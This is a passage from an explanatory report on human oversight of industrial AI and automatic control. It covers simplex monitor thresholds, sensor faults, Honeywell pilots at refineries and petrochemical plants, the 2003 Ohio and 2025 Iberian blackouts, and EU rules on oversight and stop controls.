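Both companies put simpler safeguards around a complicated controller. The general form of this design is often called a simplex architecture. A learning controller runs the process, and a simple monitor switches to a backup controller that engineers already trust if the process gets too close to a dangerous condition. The backup only has to keep the process safe, so it may waste energy.

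Cooling is well suited to this design because the backup already exists. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) says that rule-based controllers have kept data centres at suitable temperatures for many years, and proposes that a learning controller should never perform much worse than they do. It adds that safety concerns limit the use of learning controllers, and that the risk is greatest early on, when they are still experimenting.

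The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose the temperature in a vessel must not exceed 150°C. It can rise by 3°C a minute, and the backup needs 4 minutes to halt the rise, so the temperature could increase by another 12°C after the switch. The monitor therefore has to switch by 138°C. If it switched at 149°C, the vessel could reach 161°C.

The monitor also receives a reading only once a minute. If one reading is just below the threshold, the vessel can warm by almost 3°C before the next. The threshold must allow for this:

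150 − 3 × (4 + 1) = 135

At a reading of 134.9°C, the AI stays in control. A minute later, the reading could be 137.9°C, and the monitor would switch to the backup. In the worst case, the temperature would then peak at 149.9°C. Engineers can design the monitor without knowing how the AI works, because they need only know how fast the temperature can rise and how long the backup takes to stop it. An error in the AI's predictions therefore cannot disable the monitor.

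A sudden switch from the AI to the backup could upset the process, for example if the AI has a valve 70% open and the backup would set it to 40%. Google designed its transfers to be smooth for this reason. But a gradual transfer takes time, and if it delays the backup by one minute, the threshold has to fall to 132°C.

Handing control back to the AI needs as much care. If control returned automatically once the backup had cooled the vessel to 134°C, the AI could push the temperature up again, and the two controllers would keep alternating. As with the mine trucks, someone should find out why the backup took over before returning control to the AI.

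### When the sensor or the model is wrong

The 135°C threshold is safe only if the figures used to set it are right. The table shows what happens if one of them is wrong, and what threshold would have been needed.

| What differs from the plan | Highest temperature with a 135°C threshold | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150°C | 135°C |
| The sensor reads 5°C too low | 155°C | 130°C |
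| The temperature rises by 4°C a minute | 155°C | 130°C |
| The backup needs 6 minutes | 156°C | 129°C |
| A person makes the switch and takes 5 minutes | 165°C | 120°C |
| The sensor has frozen at 130°C | No limit, as the monitor never switches | None is reliable, as a sensor can freeze below any threshold |

A frozen sensor is the most dangerous of these faults, particularly if the AI and the monitor share it. The AI might add heat because the vessel appears too cool, while the monitor raises no alarm. Using several neural networks would not help, since they would all receive the same false reading and might produce similar outputs. The monitor needs its own sensor and, ideally, a check that flags any reading that stays perfectly constant.

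Smaller errors are common. Luo and colleagues found that the temperature sensors on the chillers, the machines that cool the water, drifted over time. When only one chiller was running, its sensor and the one on the shared outlet pipe should have given nearly the same reading, but they did not always. Recalibrating the sensors then caused a sudden jump in the data the AI was learning from. An operator or a computer can easily compare the two sensors at regular intervals.

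The AI's model of the process can also be wrong in ways that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Fixed rules had controlled the buildings, so many settings never changed in the historical data. A neural network could therefore predict energy use well without using the settings at all. It would be useless for control, because it would predict the same energy use for good and bad actions. The engineers discovered this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as they expected from their knowledge of the equipment.

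Limits differ in how much protection they provide. Luo and colleagues used 59 limits on the AI's actions, such as the range of a setting, which software could enforce with certainty. Another 24 applied to future readings, such as temperatures, and held only if the AI's predictions were correct. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and engineers had to work out with the building managers which limits were necessary.

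Engineers can allow for errors by switching to the backup earlier, but the learning controller may then be in charge less often. If the vessel's sensor reads 5°C low, the temperature rises by 4°C a minute and the backup needs 6 minutes, the threshold has to be 117°C. If the vessel normally runs at 125°C, the learning controller would never be in charge. Better sensors or a faster backup would then be more useful than a larger margin.

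### Earlier warnings at Port Arthur

AI can also help with emergencies by giving people more time. Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, has been testing this on a coker at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. A coker heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. If the steam pressure drops too far, a compressor shuts down and the refinery may have to burn off gas. Operators can often prevent this by cutting the steam supply to less important equipment, but they used to have little time to decide.

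According to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), the software predicted five pressure drops an average of 12 minutes in advance, which let operators reduce the load in time. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), based on a talk by refinery engineer Thomas Klein, gives 10 to 18 minutes of warning, but Ford's *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026), written for Honeywell, gives a maximum of 10.

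An average warning of 12 minutes is useful only if operators respond quickly. Under Bridges's rule that a response should take no more than half the time available, they would have 6 minutes to read the warning, choose what to shut off and do it. Some warnings must have been shorter than 12 minutes. TotalEnergies said it would benefit from 15 to 25 minutes' notice.

The reports give no figures for missed pressure drops or false warnings, which matter as much as the lead time. If 15 of every 20 warnings were false, operators would either cut steam needlessly or learn to ignore the software. By June 2026, operators had acted on at least two warnings. This shows that the warnings can be useful, but there are too few known cases to measure their reliability.

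In another part of the trial, the refinery dropped a model that predicted when to switch between coke drums. The model was 75% accurate, but switching also depended on conditions outside it. Another tool, which shows operators how colleagues have handled the same alarm, covers more than 300 measurement and control points and was still under evaluation in June. Klein, who had been pessimistic about AI in the plant, now sees a place for it but warned that it is "not plug-and-play".

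At Port Arthur, people still decide what to do, so the system adds to their time without taking away their practice.

### Borouge: giving the unusual cases to AI

The ENEOS controller does routine work, and people step in if something unusual happens. At Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, Honeywell has tested AI on some unusual situations. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) announced the project as a step towards the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale operation. Ford reports that in the pilot, an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight".

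Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) explains the design of the product Honeywell demonstrated at Ruwais. The product has three kinds of software agent. The first looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted but still give plausible readings, and so do not trigger ordinary alarms. The second uses machine learning to detect unusual patterns in the process, and the third applies fixed rules. A language model helps engineers turn written procedures into automated instructions, but experts must approve the response to each situation beforehand, so the AI does not invent one during an emergency.

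The software also runs separately from the core control system and needs no internet connection, so a company can update it without changing the basic controls. These limits are sensible, but they mean that the AI can handle only situations that someone has foreseen and prepared for. The operator must handle the rest, which is the pattern Bainbridge described.

If the software concludes that a sensor has drifted, it can replace the reading with a calculated value. This could prevent many false alarms and wrong corrections, but an unexpected reading may be correct. At Toledo, a disagreement between two level instruments was a sign that the drum contained naphtha instead of water and amine. Software that replaced one of the readings with an estimate could have hidden that sign. The operator therefore needs to know when a reading has been replaced and be able to see the original.

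The results from Ruwais are much harder to judge than those from ENEOS. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) gives three percentages, but presents them as potential gains from a successful trial. The table compares them with the figures from the other systems.

| System | Reported figure | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| ENEOS | 40% less steam | Measured against manual control |
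| Google, 2018 | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Measured against past performance |
| Two commercial facilities | 9% and 13% less energy | Measured by alternating controllers |
| Port Arthur | Five pressure drops predicted, 12 minutes ahead on average | Measured, but on very few events |
| Borouge | Up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs | Potential gains |

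Almost all of these figures come from companies that built, sold or bought the systems. They may still be accurate, and Klein's account of the model that the refinery dropped suggests that some of the people involved are candid. But suppliers have little reason to publicise trials that went badly, so the published cases are probably better than average.

The announcements about Borouge's system don't include how many abnormal situations occurred, how many the AI noticed, how many it corrected properly or how often a person stepped in. Outsiders would need these numbers to assess the system as a replacement for an operator's response. Honeywell (2026) says that predictions came 5 to 10 minutes before alarms on average, but this average covers several pilot projects, and Honeywell gives no separate figure for Ruwais. In June 2026, Borouge was still assessing whether to extend the technology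 to the rest of the complex, and Honeywell planned to begin selling it within months.

Honeywell says the system could let each operator take on more responsibilities and help less experienced staff run plants as veterans do. That may work while the AI is handling the problem. If the AI fails or encounters something new, a less experienced person with more equipment to supervise has to take over, probably with only a few minutes to understand what has happened.

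### Do operators still practise?

Bainbridge warned that skills fade when people only watch, so a company that relies on manual takeover should be able to show how its operators stay in practice. None of the accounts of these systems describes scheduled manual operation or a test of how well operators take over after months of automatic running.

The omission matters least at Google, because the local rules take over. Its operators need to know when to leave AI control, but they don't have to set the cooling by hand every five minutes. The rules still need regular trials, since equipment changes could make them out of date while they are unused.

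At Borouge, operators could lose their skill at handling upsets. If an operator used to handle one a week and the AI now resolved nine out of ten, the operator would handle one about every ten weeks, and it would be one that the AI could not resolve. Simulators could make up for the lost experience. Control Global's *Control Show Daily* (2026) reports that Honeywell presented cloud-based simulator training at the same conference as its new AI product, but does not say whether Borouge's operators use it.

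ENEOS operators have the clearest need for practice, because they used to adjust the two valves 96 times a day and the AI has eliminated that work. Staff say they learn new techniques from watching the AI, but also that a person cannot move both valves at once as it does, so they may not be able to use everything they learn. Operators may still work the valves by hand when the column starts up after maintenance, but the companies don't mention this in their accounts.

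To stay in practice, each of four crews could run the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month. The AI would then be off about 4% of the time, and because it uses 40% less steam than manual control, total steam use would rise by only about 3%. The crews could do this in calm weather, with the AI ready to resume, and would find out whether the fall-back mode still worked before they needed it.

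## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025: a missing alarm and a collapse too fast for operators

Practice with the fall-back mode helps at ENEOS because a distillation column gives operators minutes to act. On 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed about 90 seconds after its voltage began to rise, too fast for even a well-practised crew to respond. Before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had more than an hour to act, but they did not know that their alarm software had stopped working. Each blackout cut power to about 50 million people.

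### Voltage, frequency and protection

Control room staff schedule power stations and switch lines in and out of service, while automatic controllers adjust the generators from second to second. Both must keep the grid's frequency and voltage within limits.

Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, 50 in Europe. It falls across the whole grid when consumers draw more power than generators produce. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from place to place. Spain's largest lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV).

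Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing any work. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Generators can supply or absorb reactive power. Shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid, absorb it. A heavily loaded line also absorbs reactive power, but a lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

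Protection relays are the grid's interlocks. They measure the voltage, current or frequency at one place and disconnect a line, transformer or generator within a fraction of a second if the reading passes a set limit. Engineers say that equipment disconnected this way has tripped.

### The half hour before the collapse

A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators across Europe investigated the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final report in March 2026. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarizes the findings.

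At 12:03 p.m., power and voltage in Spain began to swing up and down about every 1.6 seconds. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, traces the swings to a probable control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz province. They lasted nearly five minutes and moved the voltage at some substations by about 30 kV. At 12:19, a slower oscillation began, in which the Iberian grid swung against the central European grid about every five seconds.

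Red Eléctrica made stopping the oscillations its first priority. It followed a protocol agreed with the French operator, which called for connecting more lines and reducing exports. Because the oscillations were lowering the voltage, it also disconnected shunt reactors. The Spanish government's inquiry lists the steps and their times.

| Step | Time | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect four reactors | 12:04–12:05 | Raised it |
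| Cut exports to France by 800 megawatts (MW) | Agreed from 12:04, in force from 12:07 | Raised it |
| Connect seven more lines | 12:07–12:25 | Raised it |
| Disconnect four more reactors | 12:17–12:24 | Raised it |
| Cut exports to France again | Agreed from 12:19, in force from 12:20 | Raised it |
| Cut exports to Portugal | Requested at 12:20, began at 12:27 | Raised it |
| Connect five reactors | 12:26–12:28 | Lowered it |
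| Start a gas-fired plant in the south | Ordered at 12:26, due at 14:00 | None, as the blackout came first |

The measures stopped both oscillations. But with lower exports and more lines connected, each line carried less power, which raised the voltage. Operators saw the voltage rising after 12:22 and connected five reactors, including three of the eight they had just disconnected. By 12:30, the voltage was between 410 and 420 kV, high but within Spain's limit of 435 kV, and the emergency may well have seemed to be over.

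According to pv magazine, the panel found that control room operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power required from generators and the amount they supplied. Several large conventional power stations were absorbing less reactive power than they should have, so the grid had less protection against high voltage than operators were counting on.

### Ninety seconds

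At 12:32, large solar and wind plants began to reduce their output. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they generated. A solar plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 units of power would absorb only 10 after halving its output, which would raise the voltage even if it was already too high. Small generators, including rooftop solar panels, were also switching off, and the voltage climbed steadily across the country.

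| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, disconnecting 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces trip, disconnecting 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | Frequency falls below 49.5 cycles a second and automatic load shedding begins |
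| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | Lines to Morocco and the alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:22 | Frequency passes the last load-shedding threshold, 48 cycles a second |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops and the system collapses |
| 12:33:29 | The last generator has tripped and the voltage is zero |

Each plant that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused others to trip. Only 27 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the collapse.

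Operators manually control some of the equipment that adjusts voltage. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) lists lines, shunt reactors, capacitors and transformer settings as manual. Generators, the converter stations of direct-current links and some other electronic devices respond automatically. At 12:32, about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The panel concluded that operators could not have connected the rest in time.

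### Why shedding load did not stop it

Load shedding automatically disconnects consumers when the frequency falls, so that demand matches the remaining generation. In Spain, it first switched off the hydroelectric plants' pumps, which had been drawing nearly 3,000 MW to refill reservoirs. It then disconnected customers in six steps as the frequency fell from 49 to 48 cycles a second in less than a second and a half.

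The load-shedding system worked as designed. It was meant to correct a shortage of generation, but on 28 April high voltage was causing the shortage. Disconnecting customers reduced the power flowing through the lines, which raised the voltage and, according to Red Eléctrica, spread the problem into the north of the country. More generators tripped, and the frequency continued to fall. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that load-shedding schemes often disconnect local solar panels along with customers, which removes generation as well as demand.

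An earlier choice by the operators made the shortage worse. To dampen the oscillations, they had set the direct-current link to France to carry a constant 1,000 MW from 12:11. The link kept exporting that amount while Spain was disconnecting consumers. It could not respond to a falling frequency, because the French operator had declined that function when the companies designed the link.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia's grid synchronised with Europe's. Inertia is the stored energy in heavy spinning generators that slows a change in frequency, and some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it.

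### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, ran its grid from a control room with alarms for tripped lines and overloads. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the last valid alarm arrived at 2:14 p.m. The alarm program had stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated unprocessed. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault was hidden in four million lines of code.

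The rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings, and operators could still control the grid. But without alarms, they would have had to search through many screens to find a problem, and they had no reason to do so.

At 2:41, the computer running the alarm program failed. A backup computer automatically took over all its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. A backup that runs identical software is vulnerable to the same fault. Each failure triggered an automatic page to the company's IT staff, who restarted the first computer at 3:08. Their diagnostics indicated that everything was running, so they did not ask the control room whether it was receiving alarms, which it was not.

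There were other clues. While both computers were down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59. Pens on the paper charts drew flat lines because they kept repeating the last valid reading. At 2:32, American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, phoned to say that a line between the two grids had tripped and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator saw no sign of this on his system and dismissed the report. The Task Force found that operators repeatedly used outdated information to reject correct reports from outside.

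Meanwhile, three major lines tripped after touching trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The first tripped at 3:05, while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its power shifted to other lines, and the second and third tripped at 3:32 and 3:41. An operator did not tell the IT staff about the alarms until 3:42. They discussed a full restart but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left operators with even less information for an unknown time.

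At 4:05:57, the line between the Sammis power station and the Star substation became the fourth major line to trip, and the failure spread beyond the company's control. By 4:12, the grid of the northeastern United States and Ontario had broken into several islands, most of them without power.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the council that set the industry's reliability rules, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations rather than to the alarm program or a tree. The events before the alarm failure support this. A power station near Cleveland tripped at 1:31, and FirstEnergy did not then check whether its grid could withstand another loss. When the Task Force simulated the afternoon with that station running, the first line failure created no risk of dangerous overloads. Checking at 1:31 would have given the company more than two and a half hours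 to prepare.

### When silence looks like safety

A machine with a wireless emergency stop halts when it loses the signal. In FirstEnergy's alarm system, by contrast, the absence of an alarm indicated normal conditions. The operators at Toledo had far too many alarms, but they at least knew that something was wrong.

A simple remedy is for the system to send a test alarm every minute. At FirstEnergy, a missing test alarm would have revealed the fault at about 2:15, almost an hour and a half before anyone raised it with the IT staff. The test alarm has to reach the operator's screen. Checking only that the program is running is not enough, since the IT staff there did that and were misled.

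### Time needed and time available

In both blackouts, operators failed to act before the failure became unstoppable, but for different reasons.

| | Ohio, 2003 | Spain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First usable sign | Phone call at 2:32 p.m. | Voltage rise at 12:32:00 p.m. |
| Too late to prevent the blackout | 4:05:57 p.m. | About 12:33:18 p.m. |
| Time available | 94 minutes | 78 seconds |
| Time needed | Unknown, but probably much less than 94 minutes | About 4 minutes, judging by their earlier response |
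| What operators mainly lacked | Notice and understanding | Time |

The four minutes for Spain run from 12:22, when the voltage began to rise after the second oscillation, to 12:26, when operators connected the first reactor. The operators may not have been hurrying, because the voltage was within limits. After the first oscillation began at 12:03, they disconnected a reactor within about a minute. Even at that pace, they would have had only about 18 seconds left at 12:33, and connecting five reactors had taken them roughly two minutes.

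In Ohio, the operators had time and a way to act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. That decision is hard to make on poor information, because it means blacking out part of a city to prevent a larger blackout that may never happen. When the operators realized that their alarms had failed, they had about 24 minutes left to find out what had happened to the grid and decide.

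Operators in Spain had more time to act if the count starts at 10:30, when ENTSO-E says the first significant voltage variations occurred. The southern gas plant they ordered at 12:26 needed 90 minutes to connect, so an order at 10:30 could have had it running by noon. However, Red Eléctrica considered the morning's variations normal. Conventional plants already connected were absorbing too little reactive power, and one more might not have been enough.

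Red Eléctrica made a more important decision before the morning's variations. On the evening of 27 April, a power station in Andalusia due to help control the voltage became unavailable. Another took its place overnight, but the next morning Red Eléctrica concluded from security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. People had hours to make that decision, and could have changed it if the assessments had allowed for a fast rise in voltage.

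AI assistants could help most with these slower decisions. Before an operator connects a line to dampen an oscillation, software could estimate the effect on voltage over the next ten minutes. The Ohio case shows that advice has to be selective. Around 3 p.m., software at the regional coordinator, which oversaw several companies' grids, showed several hundred possible violations of safe limits, and the Task Force found no indication that the coordinator dealt with the ones that mattered. During the last 78 seconds in Spain, operators would have spent much of the available time just reading advice, even if it was good.

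### Choosing the settings in advance

A voltage rise that becomes unstoppable in 78 seconds needs an automatic response, even though a power grid cannot leave the first 30 minutes of every disturbance to automatic systems, as Britain's nuclear regulator expects nuclear plants to do. The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* concludes more broadly that automation must replace manual interventions in the grid.

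Someone still has to decide when the reactors should switch. At the Olmedilla substation, the voltage rose from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds, about 0.26 kV a second. At that rate, it passed 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe, at about 12:32:27. A reactor set to connect after 10 seconds above 420 kV would have connected at 12:32:37, 20 seconds before the Granada transformer tripped.

The 10-second delay is meant to keep the reactor from switching on and off with every oscillation. The slower oscillation took about five seconds per cycle, so a swing above 420 kV would have ended before the delay did. But a 60-second delay would have been useless on 28 April. Engineers have to choose the delay beforehand, using simulations and records of past disturbances, because nobody can correct it during the event.

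Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that the reactors worked correctly but are static devices, either on or off, and cannot replace the continuous adjustment that power stations were obliged to provide. Reactors do have this limitation, but it does not justify leaving 42% of their capacity idle. The panel found that connecting reactors had helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, and its simulations indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica and the power stations' owners also each have an interest in drawing attention to the other's failings.

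Several other settings shaped the collapse, and different organisations had chosen them, some of them many years earlier.

| Setting | Who chose it | Effect on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Grid may operate at up to 435 kV | Spanish rules from 1998 | Left little or no margin before generators could trip |
| Solar and wind plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio | Spanish regulations | Absorption fell as output fell |
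| Voltage and delay at which a plant trips | Plant owners, within legal requirements | Some plants tripped too early |
| Load shedding responds to frequency | Designers of the defence plans | Disconnected customers and raised the voltage |
| Link to France carries constant power | Spanish and French operators, at midday | Continued to export 1,000 MW during the collapse |

People therefore oversee a fast system mainly by choosing such settings, testing them together and changing them when conditions change. This process can be slow. Red Eléctrica says that a proposed rule requiring renewable plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage was still awaiting approval at the time of the blackout, although the technology already existed.

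The panel wants solar and wind plants to control voltage wherever possible, and Spain to adopt the European limit of 420 kV. It also wants operators to see in real time how much reactive power they have in reserve. Enlit, an energy industry publication, reports that operators should also plan for rapid voltage changes and set their alarms for them. Operators cannot dependably respond within 78 seconds, even with an alarm, but a warning that reserves are low could arrive an hour earlier, while there is still time to start a power station.

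### When protection spreads the failure

Automatic devices helped to spread both blackouts, so more automation may seem an odd response. In Spain, each relay disconnected one plant to protect it and left the others with a higher voltage. The first oscillation also seems to have come from a faulty automatic controller. In Ohio, nothing had touched the Sammis–Star line, but its relay responded to heavy power flow and low voltage as if there were a short circuit, and disconnected a line that the grid badly needed.

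Protection engineers reply that the relays had the wrong settings. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips in Spain did not comply with the rules. Some relays tripped without delay, or measured the voltage inside a plant's own network instead of where the plant connects to the grid. The voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer was only 418 kV when the transformer tripped. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's settings had suited the earlier period of low voltage and changed too slowly as the voltage rose.

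Removing the protection would be worse, because excess voltage can destroy transformers and generators that take a long time to replace. Protection also limited the blackout by disconnecting the lines to France, which kept the rest of Europe supplied and left the French grid running and able to help Spain restart.

The engineers are right about the early trips, but better relay settings alone could not have saved the grid. After about 12:33:18, the voltage in some places exceeded what the rules required plants to withstand, so even correctly set relays would have disconnected them. Correct settings earlier might have delayed the collapse, but something else had to lower the voltage. Automatic reactors could do that, though they too could interact badly with other equipment. Engineers therefore need to simulate the whole grid with all its automatic devices, rather than test each device alone.

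Minor trips on ordinary days could reveal wrong settings before those settings contribute to a blackout. Between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations, and the railway company's transformers tripped at two substations in Zaragoza, although the voltage on the main grid was within limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a prelude to what may have happened elsewhere. The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection. Investigating these trips would not have helped in the 90 minutes before the blackout, but investigating similar trips in earlier weeks, if there were any, might have.

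Small solar installations are harder to check. Grid operators could not see the output of those below 1 MW, and many of these installations disconnected automatically when the voltage rose. Control rooms cannot yet predict how they will behave in the next emergency. The panel wants new requirements to make them stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.

### People and the restart

Operators again had time to act after the collapse. Within eleven minutes of it, Spain was receiving power from France at a substation near the border. Operators then built up separate islands of supply, adding generation and customers in small steps and joining the islands once they were stable. They had restored half of Spain's demand by about 10:30 p.m. and nearly all of it by 7 the next morning.

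This work depends on skills that operators almost never use on the real grid. Several regions tried to restart from their own power stations and failed, so operators supplied them from neighbouring areas. Some power stations designed to start without outside electricity had difficulty doing so. Voice links at local grid companies and power stations also failed, which slowed the work further.

The panel recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, along with communications that can run for 24 hours without the public network. It also recommends regular joint drills of the automatic defence plans, including tests of response times. All its recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

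## European law on human oversight and stop controls

European law will require companies to provide for human oversight of some AI systems and machinery before selling them, whereas the panel that investigated the Iberian blackout could only recommend changes. The AI Act sets general rules on oversight. The Machinery Regulation has more specific rules for stopping machines, for machines that learn and for remote supervision. Neither law sets a test of whether a person could step in before harm occurs.

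### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops or sells an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's online guide gives the current text of the oversight rule, *Article 14*, which covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Oversight should reduce risks, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

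The people assigned to oversight must then be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor the system.** They need to know what it can and cannot do, and to detect faults and unexpected behaviour. For a controller like the one at ENEOS, the provider might list the conditions it was trained for and warn operators when the column leaves them.
- **Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. The FirstEnergy operator who dismissed a correct phone report in 2003 may have made this mistake.
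- **Interpret its output correctly.** Operators using Honeywell's software, for example, have to know which sensor readings it has replaced with estimates.
- **Disregard, override or reverse its output**, or decide not to use the system at all. A grid operator can reconnect a shunt reactor, but nobody can reverse the stroke of a press once it has crushed something.
- **Intervene or stop the system**, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

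The requirement for a safe state is the most useful part of the last clause because it rules out a stop that switches off a reactor's cooling. But the clause covers halting the AI system, which may be only one part of a plant. A distillation column, for example, still needs a fall-back mode after its controller stops.

The five abilities cover notice, understanding and means, and the power to override covers part of authority. The operators at ENEOS could switch off the AI but phoned to ask whether they were allowed to. A separate article of the Act addresses this uncertainty by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

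The list does not mention time. An assessor could read a time requirement into the word "effectively", but the article gives no figure and no method of measurement. Technical standards could supply a figure or a method. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for the Act by the end of April 2025. The standards were late, and the delay became one of the reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

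### Which industrial systems are high-risk

One of the two ways an industrial AI system can qualify as high-risk is by serving as a safety component in running certain critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not refineries, chemical plants or mines.

The other way is through product law. This route applies when the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a pressure vessel, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

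The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds of AI system that count as safety components. Some have a safety purpose, such as stopping a machine when conditions become dangerous. Others have a different purpose, but their failure would endanger people or property. Failure includes late outputs and gradual drift as well as crashes.

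The guidelines give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire, even though saving fuel is not a safety purpose. Software that schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would lead only to discomfort or higher bills.

By the same reasoning, a plant controller that saves steam is a safety component if its failure could burst a vessel, whatever the supplier calls it. The supplier could argue otherwise if independent interlocks would reliably shut the vessel down first.

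| AI system | High-risk? | Where the oversight duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in running an electricity supply | Yes | AI Act |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that an outside body must assess | Yes | AI Act |
| Safety component of a machine that an outside body must assess | Yes | Machinery Regulation, by August 2028 |
| Optimiser whose failure would only waste energy | No | Neither law's AI rules |

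### Stopping and restarting machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. According to the EU's introduction to the new law, the directive left gaps for AI and robotics.

Every machine must have an emergency stop unless it is hand-held or hand-guided, or a stop would not reduce the risk. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger protective movements, which on a press might mean lifting the ram off a trapped hand. The rules largely match the ISO standard on emergency stops.

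The rules on restarting require that neither losing nor regaining a network connection creates a hazard, and that the machine does not start unexpectedly. These rules would be hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the truck at Goonyella, which began reversing towards an excavator when its connection returned. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this creates no hazard.

If the operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty and the machine cannot detect people there, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to get away or prevent the start. The regulation does not specify how much time. It also does not require that a supervisor have enough time to intervene in a machine that is already running.

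The regulation also requires designers to take account of human limits. They should avoid monitoring that needs long concentration, which Bainbridge considered impossible for people. Where relevant, a machine that learns should communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why, which might have reassured the nervous operators at ENEOS.

### Machines that learn

A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the machine's safety functions in a risk assessment, which must cover how the machine's behaviour is meant to change. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Somebody must be able to correct the machine at all times.

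Google took a similar approach with its cooling system. The regulation also requires machines to record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the records for a year. These records are only for authorities that ask for proof of compliance, so they will not provide the missing public figures on failures and interventions at Borouge.

If a safety function relies on machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer cannot certify it without an outside assessment. However, the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A controller that continues to learn in the factory clearly qualifies, but one that stops learning after its initial training may not, even though its decisions can be just as hard to predict.

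### The remote supervisor

For autonomous mobile machinery, European Union law distinguishes a driver, who may steer by remote control, from a supervisor, who only monitors the machine from time to time. The supervisor may stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but the machine must perform its safety functions by itself. It must work in an enclosed zone with protection around the edge, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is switched off.

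The supervisor must receive a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and an alert about any danger that requires intervention. The remote operator at Wilpinjong had neither, and the dozer could not detect the excavator.

These rules would have addressed the main technical failures there. But they do not limit how many machines one person may supervise, and a complete view of one dozer helps little while the supervisor is busy with another. They also set no minimum time between an alert and the harm it warns of.

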